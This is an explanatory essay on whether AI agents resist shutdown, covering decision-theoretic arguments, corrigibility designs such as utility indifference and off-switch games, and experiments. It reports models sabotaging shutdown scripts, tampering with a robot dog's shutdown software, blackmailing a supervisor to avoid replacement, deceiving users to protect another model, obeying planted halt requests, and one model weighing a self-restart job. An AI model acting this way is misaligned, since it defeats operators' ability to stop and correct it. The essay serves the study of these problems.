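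Thorstad disputes the assumption in step 2. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. The assumption implies that an agent with the same experience would be as likely to steal it as to walk away. Thorstad argues that current AI models instead learn general features such as theft and apply them, imperfectly, to new cases.

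How often an agent shuts down depends heavily on how likely each reward function is. Suppose one reward function favours shutdown and three others don't. If all four are equally likely, the agent shuts down 25% of the time. If training makes the one that favours shutdown nine times as likely as each of the others, the agent shuts down 75% of the time.

Defenders can say that shutdown requests and catastrophic risks may be so rare in training that agents have little to generalise from. Thorstad accepts that this could be a real concern and that more experience of both might make agents safer. But this is a claim about what training contains, and the theorem provides no evidence for it.

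### Thornley's theorem

Thornley's approach avoids counting goals. He asks what an agent will do if it already prefers one result to the other. At a given moment, his agent can do one of three things with its shutdown button:

- leave it alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g
- try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to f
- try to cause the press, which raises the probability to h

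If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down immediately. Let U be what the agent expects if the button stays unpressed, and P what it expects after a press. If U and P are numbers, preventing the press is worth (g − f)(U − P) more than leaving the button alone, which is positive whenever U is greater than P. With g = 0.05, f = 0, U = 10 and P = 0, the difference is 0.5, the amount the robot gained by disabling its switch.

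Thornley's first theorem reaches the same conclusion without numbers. An agent that prefers U to P will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers P to U will reliably try to cause it. The theorem holds for any agent that meets six conditions:

1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. It looks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do after each action and judging the action accordingly.
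3. It doesn't care whether it tried to manipulate the button, only about everything else that happens.
4. It doesn't mind when probability shifts between prospects that it ranks equally.
5. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

The set-up also assumes that manipulating the button costs nothing and changes only the chance of a press.

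An agent in this set-up that has such a preference and still leaves the button alone must break at least one condition, so designers can use the list to look for one to drop. Most of them are hard to give up. An agent that broke the second couldn't plan even one step ahead, and one that broke the sixth would handle uncertainty badly. The third is the natural candidate, but breaking it means training the agent to dislike tampering, which has the problems already described. Thornley briefly reviewed the conditions and found none that a useful agent could clearly break in a way that would keep it under control.

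### Why useful agents have a stronger incentive

The first theorem applies only to agents that have a preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents often have such a preference. For example, suppose an agent that discovers facts can find between zero and five in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length.

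Suppose the agent has no preference between three facts in a short run and two in a long one. Then it must prefer four facts in the short run to two in the long one, because it prefers four facts to three. It must also prefer two facts in the long run to two in the short one, because it prefers three facts to two. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so at most six of the 36 possible pairs are ties, and the agent has a preference in the other 30. This assumes that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes, and one of the designs for accepting shutdown drops that assumption.

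An agent that draws finer distinctions is better at its job and has more preferences about when its run ends. Some of these preferences favour an early shutdown, and an agent that acted on them would cause false stops. The preferences could also be slight. If U is only a little greater than P, even a small drawback to tampering outweighs the difference.

The third theorem considers what an agent would give up to avoid being shut down, and shows that a more patient agent would give up more. Suppose an agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which is a low standard of patience for a useful researcher. Someone will shut it down tomorrow unless it spends today preventing that. It can find 50 facts today and then be shut down, or find none today and 101 tomorrow. It chooses the second option, giving up a whole day's work to keep running.

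If a fact tomorrow is worth half as much to the agent as a fact today, it will give up at most 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. If a fact tomorrow is worth nine-tenths as much, it will give up at most 90. A developer could make the agent so impatient that it never gives up anything today to stay free tomorrow, but it would then also neglect all other preparation for tomorrow, such as testing its equipment before an experiment. Thornley instead proposes making sure that the agent would always have to give up more to manipulate the button than it is willing to. That gets harder as agents get more patient, and the earlier penalty calculation shows how quickly the required sacrifice can grow.

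### Agents that prefer to stop once someone asks

Thorstad accepts most of Thornley's conditions for the sake of argument but questions the situation they describe. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it, but once Thorstad tells him to drop it, the dog would rather drop it. Thornley's theorem covers what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop, whereas people who worry about catastrophe need to know what it will do afterwards.

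A request could change an agent's preference by changing its beliefs. Suppose the agent values finishing a task at 10 and a disaster at −1,000, and thinks carrying on has a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster. Carrying on is worth about 9. If an urgent request to stop raises that estimate to 5%, carrying on is worth about −40, and the agent should want to shut down. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike the act of defying a request, which breaks Thornley's third condition.

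The first of these effects depends on whether the agent trusts the person. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The same paper finds that an agent certain of its goal has a reason to disable the switch unless the person never makes mistakes. Thorstad's agent needs some doubt about its own judgement, and some designers try to build that doubt in.

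Defenders also reply that an agent that obeys requests may still try to prevent them. A dog that drops things when told to may likewise learn to eat them out of sight. If an agent would lose 10 units by complying with a request, and there is a 5% chance that someone will make one, then it gains 0.5 units on average by keeping people from finding a reason to ask. Unlike an agent that wants to avoid disasters, one that merely obeys commands would not welcome a warning that gave people such a reason. So testing whether a system stops when asked may not detect one that keeps people from asking.

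### From resistance to catastrophe

The claim that an agent may resist shutdown is much weaker than the claim that it would resist shutdown even if continuing to run led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss. Thorstad mainly objects that people use arguments for the weaker claim to support the stronger one.

A catastrophe would ruin most of the goals that people give to agents. The hospital robot can't deliver medicine if there are no patients, so its own goal gives it a reason to stop before causing one. An agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of π has no such reason, but someone would have to explain how training produced an agent with no other goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point about power. An argument that an agent would disempower humanity must show both that power would help the agent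 with many of its goals and that the agent would accept humanity's disempowerment to gain that power.

Thornley argues that we should worry partly because it is hard to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that failing to do what people want is a long way from causing a catastrophe after being emphatically warned not to. He notes that his dog doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". The comparison is reassuring only if training gives an AI something like a dog's attachment to its owner, and neither Thornley nor Thorstad has shown whether it does.

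Tarsney defends part of the argument but is unsure how much weight to give the argument as a whole. He thinks it is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with complete control of events, so such agents might accept large sacrifices and risks to get it. He thinks the argument may be of little use for predicting behavior in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful face rivals and lose a lot by seeking more power. He adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

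The weaker claim also matters to operators. Leftover credentials were one reason OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026 took so long. An agent with no plan to harm people could delay a shutdown in the same way if it kept spare credentials because they made its task slightly more likely to succeed. An incentive as small as the robot's 0.5 can be enough to make the agent keep them, if nothing else it cares about outweighs that incentive.

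## How current AI models respond to being stopped

Researchers have begun to test whether AI models act on incentives to avoid shutdown. In most of these tests, they give a model a task, tell it to stop before it has finished, and see what it does.

### A shutdown notice during a maths test

In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) of Palisade Research, an independent AI safety organisation, asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model received a warning that running the command again would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

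The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the user's message also told them to allow a shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs. Grok 4 responded much less to such instructions. The first and last figures in this table come from News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*, and the others from Thorstad.

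| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| None about shutdown | 92.6% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interrupts the task | 67% |
| Allowing it takes priority over every other instruction | 2% |
| Allow the shutdown (in the system prompt) | 97% |

Grok 4 resisted more when the instruction was moved to the system prompt. The opposite was expected, because the system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, which a model should rank above a user's messages. BlueDot, which organises training in AI safety, also notes this pattern in the study's results. The reason is unclear, but one guess is that a model gives more weight to an instruction that appears next to the task.

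Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. They told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and that the way to allow it was to keep running the command. According to Thorstad, this eliminated the resistance in all three models they tested. The resistance didn't return when they added that the shutdown would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. In another version, the shutdown came only after the model had submitted its answers, and every model complied. A model that valued its own survival would have had just as much reason to resist a shutdown at that point.

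BlueDot published a one-week project that repeated both experiments on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. With the original instructions, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Schlatter and colleagues' larger sample. With the clearer instructions, it didn't resist in any of another 100 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The project also reworded the system prompt, the user's message and the questions all at once, so its results can't show which change mattered.

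Thorstad adds that the maths test involved no serious harm, that it is a single study of a single task, and that Grok 4 accounts for most of the resistance that remained after the models received instructions. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This seems right for models with clear instructions. But an operator can't foresee every conflict between a task and a shutdown, and in the original experiment some models resisted shutdown when nobody had told them which took priority.

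### A robot dog and its shutdown button

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a physical version of the test. A language model was instructed to patrol a room using a robot dog, which it controlled by viewing the dog's camera feed and sending movement commands. Pressing a red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action.

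When the model saw a person press the button, it interfered with the shutdown software in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to show a difference between the two, because 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

The model could resist only because the button worked through software it could change and the shutdown waited for the robot's next action. If the button had triggered a category 0 stop, wired to cut the motors' power directly, the model could not have altered the mechanism or acted before the power was cut. The robot dog might have fallen over, but a small robot falling in an empty room would probably not hurt anyone.

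### Blackmail and the protection of other models

In a test by Anthropic, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports that Anthropic put 16 models through similar tests, and that models from several developers blackmailed people or leaked sensitive information in some of them. Anthropic said it hadn't seen such behaviour in real use of Claude.

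These scenarios are highly artificial, since the emails contained both a threat to the model and the means to counter it. But unfinished work doesn't easily explain the results, because most of the models still resorted to blackmail when Anthropic gave them no particular goal and said that the replacement would have the same priorities. Anthropic suspected several causes, including self-preservation, poor reasoning about what was good for the company, and distrust of the scenario.

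Rogelberg also describes a 2026 working paper by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a task that would lead to another AI model being shut down. All seven acted to protect the other model. Their methods included deceiving the user and disabling the shutdown. The researchers suggest that the models may have been imitating the way people protect each other, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

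This was another staged scenario, and it provides little evidence about whether a model protects itself. The result matters more to companies that use one AI model to monitor another, because a monitor biased against shutdowns may not report a problem that would justify one.

### Shutdown requests in the middle of recorded work

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and researchers can learn only so much from a few invented scenarios. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, therefore insert shutdown requests into recordings of agents doing programming work. Their method has four steps:

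1. They record an agent at work on a task, or take an existing recording.
2. They cut the recording at some point and add a shutdown request.
3. They give the result to the model under test and ask for its next response.
4. They note whether the model stops, postpones the shutdown, refuses it or simply carries on with the task.

The test software blocks all of the model's task commands. The model's instructions identify a trusted operator by a code derived from the operator's cryptographic key, and the model can use the software to check whether that operator signed the request to stop. The check is optional, and the model still has to decide whether to stop after seeing the result.

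The recordings cover three sets of 50 tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains real software faults to repair, Terminal-Bench 2 contains difficult jobs on a computer's command line, and SWE-chat contains sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent. The six kinds of request were:

- a plain order to stop
- an emergency halt from a human overseer
- a production failure that required the agent's computing resources
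- a scheduled shutdown
- the cancellation of the task
- a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process

Biyani and colleagues sent each request to seven models at ten points in each recording, which makes 63,000 tests. This table shows how often each model postponed the shutdown, refused it or carried on working:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
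|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

Most models nearly always obeyed, but a good result on one set of tasks didn't guarantee a good result on another. Qwen disobeyed thirteen times as often on Terminal-Bench 2 as on SWE-bench Verified. The sets also differ in how the model receives the request and how the researchers score its reply, so the tasks themselves may not explain the whole difference.

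These figures exclude replies that neither stopped nor continued the work, such as empty or garbled ones. Such replies made up another 2.4% of the total on SWE-bench Verified, 6.0% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.9% on SWE-chat. DeepSeek clearly agreed to stop in only 71.5% of the Terminal-Bench tests, because 20% of its replies were of this kind. How much this matters depends on the harness, which might treat an empty reply as the end of the job or ask the model to try again.

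Even a low rate of disobedience adds up when many agents are running. If an operator asks 20 agents to stop and each independently has a 3.6% chance of disobeying, the chance that at least one disobeys is about 52%. Among 1,200 agents, the number in OpenAI's July 2026 test, about 43 would disobey on average. An operator who ends the agents' processes through the harness doesn't need the models to obey.

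### Who sent the request?

Biyani and colleagues also ran the tests without a way to check a signature. The instructions no longer named a trusted operator, and the request was plain text that anyone could have written. Each model gave about 300 responses on each of the two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.

Without the check, every model disobeyed more often on at least one benchmark, and all but Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek did so on both. Grok 4.6 always obeyed on SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSeek disobeyed slightly less often on Terminal-Bench 2. The average disobedience rate across the seven models rose from about 4% to 17% on Terminal-Bench 2 and from 0.8% to 6.6% on SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, Kimi's from 3.9% to 29.1% and Fable 5's from 0% to 23%.

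A model may be right to ignore an unsigned request, because agents read files, web pages and messages from strangers, any of which may contain a false order. To test whether models obey such orders, the researchers planted 32 requests for each model, hiding the overseer's emergency halt in data that the agent read during its Terminal-Bench tasks, such as a spreadsheet or a piece of code. The right response was to keep working, so stopping counted as a false stop.

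| Model | Ordinary requests disobeyed | Planted requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

The models that most readily obeyed ordinary requests to stop were often also the easiest to stop with a planted request. Someone who could edit a file that Gemini was going to read could usually stop it by adding such a request. Planted requests never stopped Qwen, but it also ignored nearly half of the ordinary ones. If a model can't tell the two kinds apart, becoming more suspicious makes it obey fewer planted requests but also ignore more ordinary ones.

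DeepSeek did fairly well on both measures, so the trade-off isn't rigid. But 5 out of 32 could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 33%. The two columns also differ in the kinds of request they cover, not only in the source of the request. The first averages over all six kinds, while the second uses only the emergency halt, which models disobeyed least when it arrived in the ordinary way.

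The signature check should ease this trade-off by letting a model obey the operator and ignore everyone else. In the main tests, models that received confirmation of the signature did disobey less often. Biyani and colleagues' figures imply the following rates:

| | Signature confirmed | No confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| SWE-chat | 1.1% | 2.0% |

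This doesn't prove that checking made the models more obedient, because they chose whether to check, and a model inclined to obey may also be inclined to check. GPT-5.6-Sol confirmed only 7% of signatures on Terminal-Bench 2, yet its rate of disobedience was 0.3% with the check available and 3.7% without it. Part of the improvement could come from telling the model in advance that a trusted operator may stop it.

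### Reasons the models gave

Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the disobedient replies from the main tests by the reason they gave. The labels describe what a model wrote, which may not be what caused its behaviour. Each figure is a percentage of the labelled replies:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
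| The request looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop but chooses to postpone | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Reads the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

Most of the suspicious replies on Terminal-Bench 2 came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check in these cases. It disobeyed 27.5% of the requests that cited a production failure. Some suspicion of such requests is reasonable, because scammers also invent emergencies that leave no time for questions. But it was unreasonable to ignore the check, which would have shown in one step whether a request was genuine.

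In each set, the model put the task first, called it nearly finished or treated the request as a deadline in 28% to 35% of the labelled replies. After receiving a token-budget warning with an instruction to terminate immediately, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In another test, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine but postponed it because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted".

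On SWE-bench Verified, the effect of the stop request's timing fits this explanation. Disobedience rose from 0.3% when the request came in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% when it came in the last tenth, and claims to be nearly finished became more common. On Terminal-Bench 2, the rate was lowest at the end, largely because Qwen showed less suspicion by then. On SWE-chat, the rate barely changed.

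Cancelling the task produced the least disobedience in all three sets, between 0.3% and 1.1%. The message said that nobody would use the agent's changes, so finishing them had no value. This amounts to setting V to zero in the calculation of what disabling a switch is worth, which removes the incentive to disable it. The six messages differ in several other ways, so the result supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

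Some of the disobedience may simply come from models misunderstanding the controls. In SWE-chat, nearly half of the replies labelled disobedient to the plain order to stop accepted the order but chose the action that postpones a shutdown. A clearer menu of actions might prevent much of the disobedience. Almost all of the disobedience to that order came from Qwen, which disobeyed it 18.2% of the time.

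An operator who looks only for open refusals would miss most disobedience. The model formally postponed or refused the shutdown in only 17% of disobedient replies on SWE-bench Verified and 29% on Terminal-Bench 2. In most of the rest, it issued its next command. As with a remote stop, the operator has to check whether the activity has ended.

### What these tests can miss

Models may have behaved well in ShutdownMod because they recognised that they were being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average was above 0.9 for both benchmarks. The SWE-chat recordings scored 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 with it, close to the 0.81 the same two models gave to transcripts from real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the best guide to everyday behaviour, though the models under test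 may judge differently from the two that gave the estimates.

All three sets involve software, and every goal came from the task the model was given. The tests can't show how a model would behave if training had given it a goal that nobody intended. They also start only when the request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score.

An AI agent may respond to an expected shutdown before anyone asks it to stop, as in a case OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. An internal model assisting a researcher learned from a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, but dropped the idea. It saved handover notes, warned the researcher of the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it updated its own configuration and completed the move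 to the new environment by itself.

A good assistant would do much of this before a planned interruption. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the behaviour didn't amount to misalignment, but that a model that considers and prepares for its own shutdown could make other incidents more serious. The same notes and access key would help an agent continue after people had decided to stop it permanently.

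### Unfinished work or a drive to survive

The title of Schlatter and colleagues' study, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, attributes the behaviour to the task. But one of their results seems to point to self-preservation. Models resisted more often when told they would "never run again", according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*. A model that cared only about the task might react the same way, because a permanent shutdown also removes any chance of finishing it later. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda warned models of a permanent replacement but made the order of priority clear, none resisted. Models might still have a slight preference for continuing that a clear instruction outweighs.

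Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* summarises an essay by the psychologist Peter J. Marshall, who considers it an open question why some resistance to shutdown persisted after clear instructions. He also warns against comparing a model that interferes with a shutdown to a rabbit that runs from a fox. A rabbit stays alive only by constantly rebuilding its own body. For example, it replaces the lining of its gut every few days, using food absorbed through that lining. A computer program doesn't keep operating in the same sense that a rabbit stays alive.

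ShutdownMod's list of reasons had no category for self-preservation, so any such statement would have ended up under "Other", and many replies gave no reason at all. The tests therefore can't rule out that a model sometimes acts to preserve itself. But unfinished work and uncertainty about who sent the request explain much of the behaviour that researchers have measured, and none of the experiments shows a settled drive to survive. Clearer priorities and a signature check help operators with those two causes, but they would give a model no reason to stop if it were acting to preserve itself.

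## Designs meant to make a system accept being stopped

Clarifying an instruction doesn't remove an agent's incentive to stay on if it gains by doing so. To remove that incentive, a designer has to change the agent's goal or the way it learns and chooses. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues named the property they wanted "corrigibility". As Thorstad sets out their definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety mechanisms, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. It should also do its ordinary job well, and this requirement causes most of the difficulty.

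### Compensation for being shut down

The oldest proposal, utility indifference, comes from a report by Stuart Armstrong. The designer compensates the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown. On a trip worth 10 units with a 5% chance of shutdown, the delivery robot could expect 9.5 units if it left its switch alone and 9.9 if it disabled the switch. If the designer gives the robot 10 units whenever someone shuts it down, leaving the switch alone is worth 10, and the robot has no reason to disable it.

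The credit has to be the right size. With a credit of 7, leaving the switch alone is worth 9.85, which is still less than disabling it. With a credit of 12, the robot gains 2 units by getting itself shut down. *Utility indifference*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment and mathematics, warns that such an agent might build an arm to press its own button or, more worryingly, get its programmers to press it.

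No designer can work out the right credit for every situation in advance, so Armstrong's agent calculates it. The agent has two utility functions, which are numerical rankings of outcomes that it tries to make as high as possible on average. One covers normal work and the other covers shutting down properly. The credit is

θ = max E[U_normal] − max E[U_shutdown]

where E stands for the average the agent expects, and each maximum is over everything it could do. Adding θ to the shutdown score makes the best shutdown exactly as good as the best continuation.

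But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the switch working. If the robot's switch breaks and repairing it would lower the robot's score from 10 to 9.9, the robot won't repair it. The formula can even reward sabotage. Suppose the robot could save a little time by removing the software that lowers its load safely during a shutdown, which would make a shutdown worth −50. The credit then rises from 10 to 60, so the robot still expects 10 whether or not it is shut down. Arbital attributes this objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. Because the formula subtracts the shutdown score, it cancels any damage the agent does to that score, and the agent behaves as if only its normal work mattered.

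Freezing the credit causes a different problem. Suppose that in the morning the robot sets the credit at 10 units, but in the afternoon it will be carrying something worth 20 and will recalculate. By the morning calculation, an afternoon shutdown would lose 10 units. After recalculating, the robot will be indifferent to shutdown and do nothing to prevent that loss, so in the morning it has a reason to interfere with its later calculation.

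Another version leaves out the credit and has the agent choose as if the button had a fixed chance of being pressed, say 25%, whatever it does. The agent then has no reason to try to change that chance, but it can still affect the circumstances in which the button is pressed. It could buy a lottery ticket and commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses. The button then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the agent acts as if it had a 75% chance of winning. It could treat an approaching asteroid the same way, by committing itself to pressing the button if the asteroid hits. Later repairs to this rule have their own problems, and Arbital describes the question as open.

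A comment on Arbital's article objects that indifference treats only a symptom. People hoped an agent would accept correction out of some kind of intellectual humility, and an agent that is merely compensated has no such humility.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this narrower problem in 2016. An agent is safely interruptible if being interrupted doesn't teach it to prevent interruptions.

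Some common methods already have this property. Suppose the hospital robot can take a short corridor, worth 10 if nobody stops it, or a long one worth 7. Staff halt it on half its trips through the short corridor, and a halted trip is worth 0. Two standard learning methods draw different lessons:

- Sarsa values a place by what the agent actually does next. It learns that the short corridor is worth 5 on average, so the robot takes the long one and meets the staff less often.
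- Q-learning values a place by the best action available there. When staff force the robot to stand still, it learns that standing still earns nothing, but it continues to value the corridor at 10 because it could have driven on.

The Q-learning robot keeps using the short corridor and letting staff stop it. It earns 5 a trip when it could have earned 7, so the safety tax is 2. If staff were stopping it because it drove dangerously, the interruptions alone wouldn't teach it to drive better.

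According to Arbital, programmers can easily alter Sarsa so that it treats an interruption as if the best action had followed. Orseau and Armstrong proved that interrupted learners of both kinds can still approach the best behaviour for their task in the long run if the interruptions meet certain conditions.

Orseau and Armstrong don't seem to have claimed that this was a general solution to the off-switch problem, though the media reported it as one. Their learners accept interruptions because they have no concept of them. An agent that understands how its shutdown would affect its goal doesn't have to learn by being interrupted. For example, the OpenAI model that prepared for its own shutdown learned of it from a Slack conversation.

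### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* adds uncertainty about the goal, which indifference lacks. Its robot wants only what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It can take the action at once, bypassing its switch, turn itself off, or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it.

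1. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible. Turning itself off is worth 0. On its own, the robot can therefore expect the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0).
2. A person who knows U and never errs allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)].
3. The robot gains **E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)** by waiting. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

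Suppose the hospital robot is 90% sure that it has the right drug. Delivering the right drug is worth 10, and delivering the wrong one is worth −50. Delivering without asking is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. Letting a reliable nurse check first is worth 9, because the nurse stops the bad deliveries and allows the rest. The robot therefore expects to gain 5 by letting the nurse stop it.

Real people make mistakes. In the simplest case, the person errs with the same probability *e* whatever the action is worth. Each mistake either blocks something good or allows something bad, and loses the size of U, written |U|. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)] − eE|U|. If the action looks good on average, the robot should wait as long as

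e < (E[max(U, 0)] − E[U]) / E|U|

To put numbers on this, suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where Φ is the share of the standard bell curve below a given point and φ is the curve's height there. E|U| is twice that amount minus μ. For an action with a mean value of 1, this gives:

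| Standard deviation | Chance the action is harmful | Gain from a reliable person | Highest error rate at which the robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | 7% |
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% |
| 4 | 40% | 1.15 | 35% |

A fairly uncertain robot defers to a person who is wrong 20% of the time, but a confident robot defers only to a person who is almost always right. A robot that expected its supervisor to err 30% of the time, the rate at which volunteers missed rare tools, would bypass the switch in the first three rows.

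*The Off-Switch Game* uses a milder model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means more mistakes. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that the robot then waits if |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). With a mean μ of 1 and a standard deviation σ of 2, the robot waits for β up to 2. At that limit, the person would allow an action worth −2 about 27% of the time, but one worth −10 less than 1% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit on β falls to 0.125, at which the person would allow the action worth −2 about once in nine million times.

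### What uncertainty costs

A designer might respond by making the robot very unsure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* tests this by simulating a robot that gets a rough indication of what each customer wants. The robot did the most good when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from. A robot with no idea what people want can't pick a sensible action to propose.

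The game also assigns no value to the person's time. If each question takes up nurse time worth 0.05 units, the robot with a standard deviation of 2 should still ask, because asking gains it 0.40. The robot with a standard deviation of 0.5 would gain only 0.004, so it should go ahead without asking.

A harder problem is that the robot defers less as it learns. Suppose it starts with a standard deviation of 2, and each observation of what people want is as imprecise as that first belief. After fifteen observations, the standard deviation is down to 0.5. If the mean is still 1, the highest rate of human error at which the robot still defers has dropped from 22% to 0.4%. This is harmless if the robot has learned the right thing. But if its designers gave it a mistaken idea of what counts as evidence, it may become confident in the wrong goal and stop deferring when people most need to correct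 it.

The philosopher Sven Neth raises two further doubts in *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025). First, an agent may not value learning. The derivation assumes that the agent ranks its options by their average value, but some other ways of handling risk lead an agent to turn down free information. Second, an agent that does value learning may not learn people's actual preferences. The derivation assumes that the person's choice reveals whether U is positive, but a robot that believes a nurse switches it off whenever she is busy learns little when she does so.

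### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that an agent may bypass even a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares.

In their example, an AI assistant has written code to delete some files. The code works properly either on version 1.0 of the user's operating system (legacy code) or on version 2.0 (modern code). Only the assistant knows which kind of code it has written, and only the user knows which version is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

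| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user must decide based on the version alone. The average is −1 on version 1.0, so the user says no, and 2 on version 2.0, so the user says yes. The overall average is 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, the user can then infer that the code is modern, and allows it only on version 2.0. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best they can do without talking.

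Giving the user more information can leave them with fewer chances to say no. In a variant with three versions, the assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. When the user can see the whole number, the best plan has the assistant run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

If the assistant told the user which kind of code it had written, the user could approve the two good combinations and reject the rest, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But an assistant that can pass on only part of it may defer less than one that can't communicate at all. An agent that has read ten thousand documents can pass on only part of what it knows, because nobody has time to hear it all.

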